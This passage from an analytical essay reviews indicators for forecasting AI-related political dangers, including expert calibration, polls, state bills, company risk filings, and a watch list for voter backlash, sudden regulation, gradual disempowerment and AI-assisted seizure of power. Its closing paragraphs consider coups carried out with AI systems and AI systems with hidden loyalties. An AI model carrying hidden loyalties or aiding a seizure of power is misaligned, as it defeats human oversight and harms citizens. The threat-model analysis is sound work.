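Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, asks for probabilities of specific events, so it can check whether their forecasts are too pessimistic. Its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* groups past forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. Bright Line Watch uses the gap to correct new forecasts for pessimism. It also found that the experts who engage most with the subject are more accurate, which gives some support to expert ratings like V-Dem's. The correction relies on past events, so it can't be applied to forecasts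 of something that has never happened.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares expert forecasts with those of Metaculus users and three AI forecasting companies. As the questions resolve, the results should show whether experts predict threats to democracy more accurately than general forecasters do.

### Polls, bills and company filings

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and was 50% in 2025. Concern was therefore roughly flat from 2023 to 2025, yet voters backed nearly every limit on data centres in November 2026. Questions about feelings do not measure whether people will vote on them, so polls about a specific data centre, or about which issue will decide someone's vote, would be a better guide.

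Bills show what politicians think voters want. The number of bills is not a useful indicator, because all 50 states considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 of them together adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. A bill that passes a chamber is much stronger evidence, because legislators have voted for it.

Companies must tell shareholders about serious risks to their business. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material risk from AI in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Much of that rise probably reflects lawyers copying each other's wording, because a company that mentions a danger is harder to sue if it happens. Specific disclosures tend to come too late to help with forecasting. Nvidia announced the export restriction on its H20 chip only after officials had informed it, and its shares fell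 within hours.

### A watch list for four dangers

| Danger | Best indicator | Likely notice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter backlash | Bills that pass a chamber and measures that reach the ballot, then event contracts close to the vote | Months | What investors will make of the result |
| Sudden regulation | Leaders' public statements and draft rules, with AI forecasts on broadly worded questions | Months for a law, days or none for an order | How harsh the rule will be |
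| Slow loss of control over institutions | Yearly change in experts' ratings, checked against records such as election results | Years, with a delay in publication | Decline that leaves elections and courts formally intact |
| Seizure of power using AI | None with a record | Unknown | |

The list would have worked fairly well for predicting a backlash in 2026. Someone who followed that year's data-centre bills in Virginia, New York and Maine, and then the ballot measures, would have expected more limits on data centres in November, but not the Nasdaq's fall two days after the vote.

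For sudden regulation, the wording of the forecasting question matters most. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, a forecaster could have asked whether the government would restrict access to any released AI model before the end of the year. If the forecast had been 15%, spread evenly over the remaining 45 weeks or so, the chance in any one week would have been under 0.4%, including the week in June when the restriction happened. A company could use such a forecast to decide whether to prepare a backup supplier, but not when to switch.

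No measure of slow loss of control exists yet. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot index of how well countries could resist democratic decline worsened by AI. Scores range from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the ten highest-scoring countries are all liberal democracies. So far the index adds little to what a democracy rating already shows, and it is too new to have a track record.

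*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments serve people partly because they need their work and taxes, so another possible indicator is the share of public revenue that comes from wages. Income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, although income tax also falls on investment income. If the share from wages fell steadily while total revenue grew, the government would be depending less on its citizens' work, regardless of how experts rated its elections. Nobody has tested whether such a fall comes before citizens lose political influence.

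The coup models rely mainly on signs of military discontent, but a plot that relied on AI systems might not need discontented soldiers. Prices and polls would help only if someone outside the plot knew of it. If a head of state were behind the plot, experts' ratings might reflect his dismissing officials and removing legal limits on his power, but probably only months later.

Even a good indicator would be hard to act on because such seizures are rare. Suppose the chance of one is 0.5% a year, and an indicator catches half of them and raises a false alarm in only 1% of other years. It would do better than almost any indicator described above, but four out of five of its alarms would still be false. More direct evidence would have to come from checking whether the AI systems that governments and armies use have hidden loyalties, and who can give them orders.
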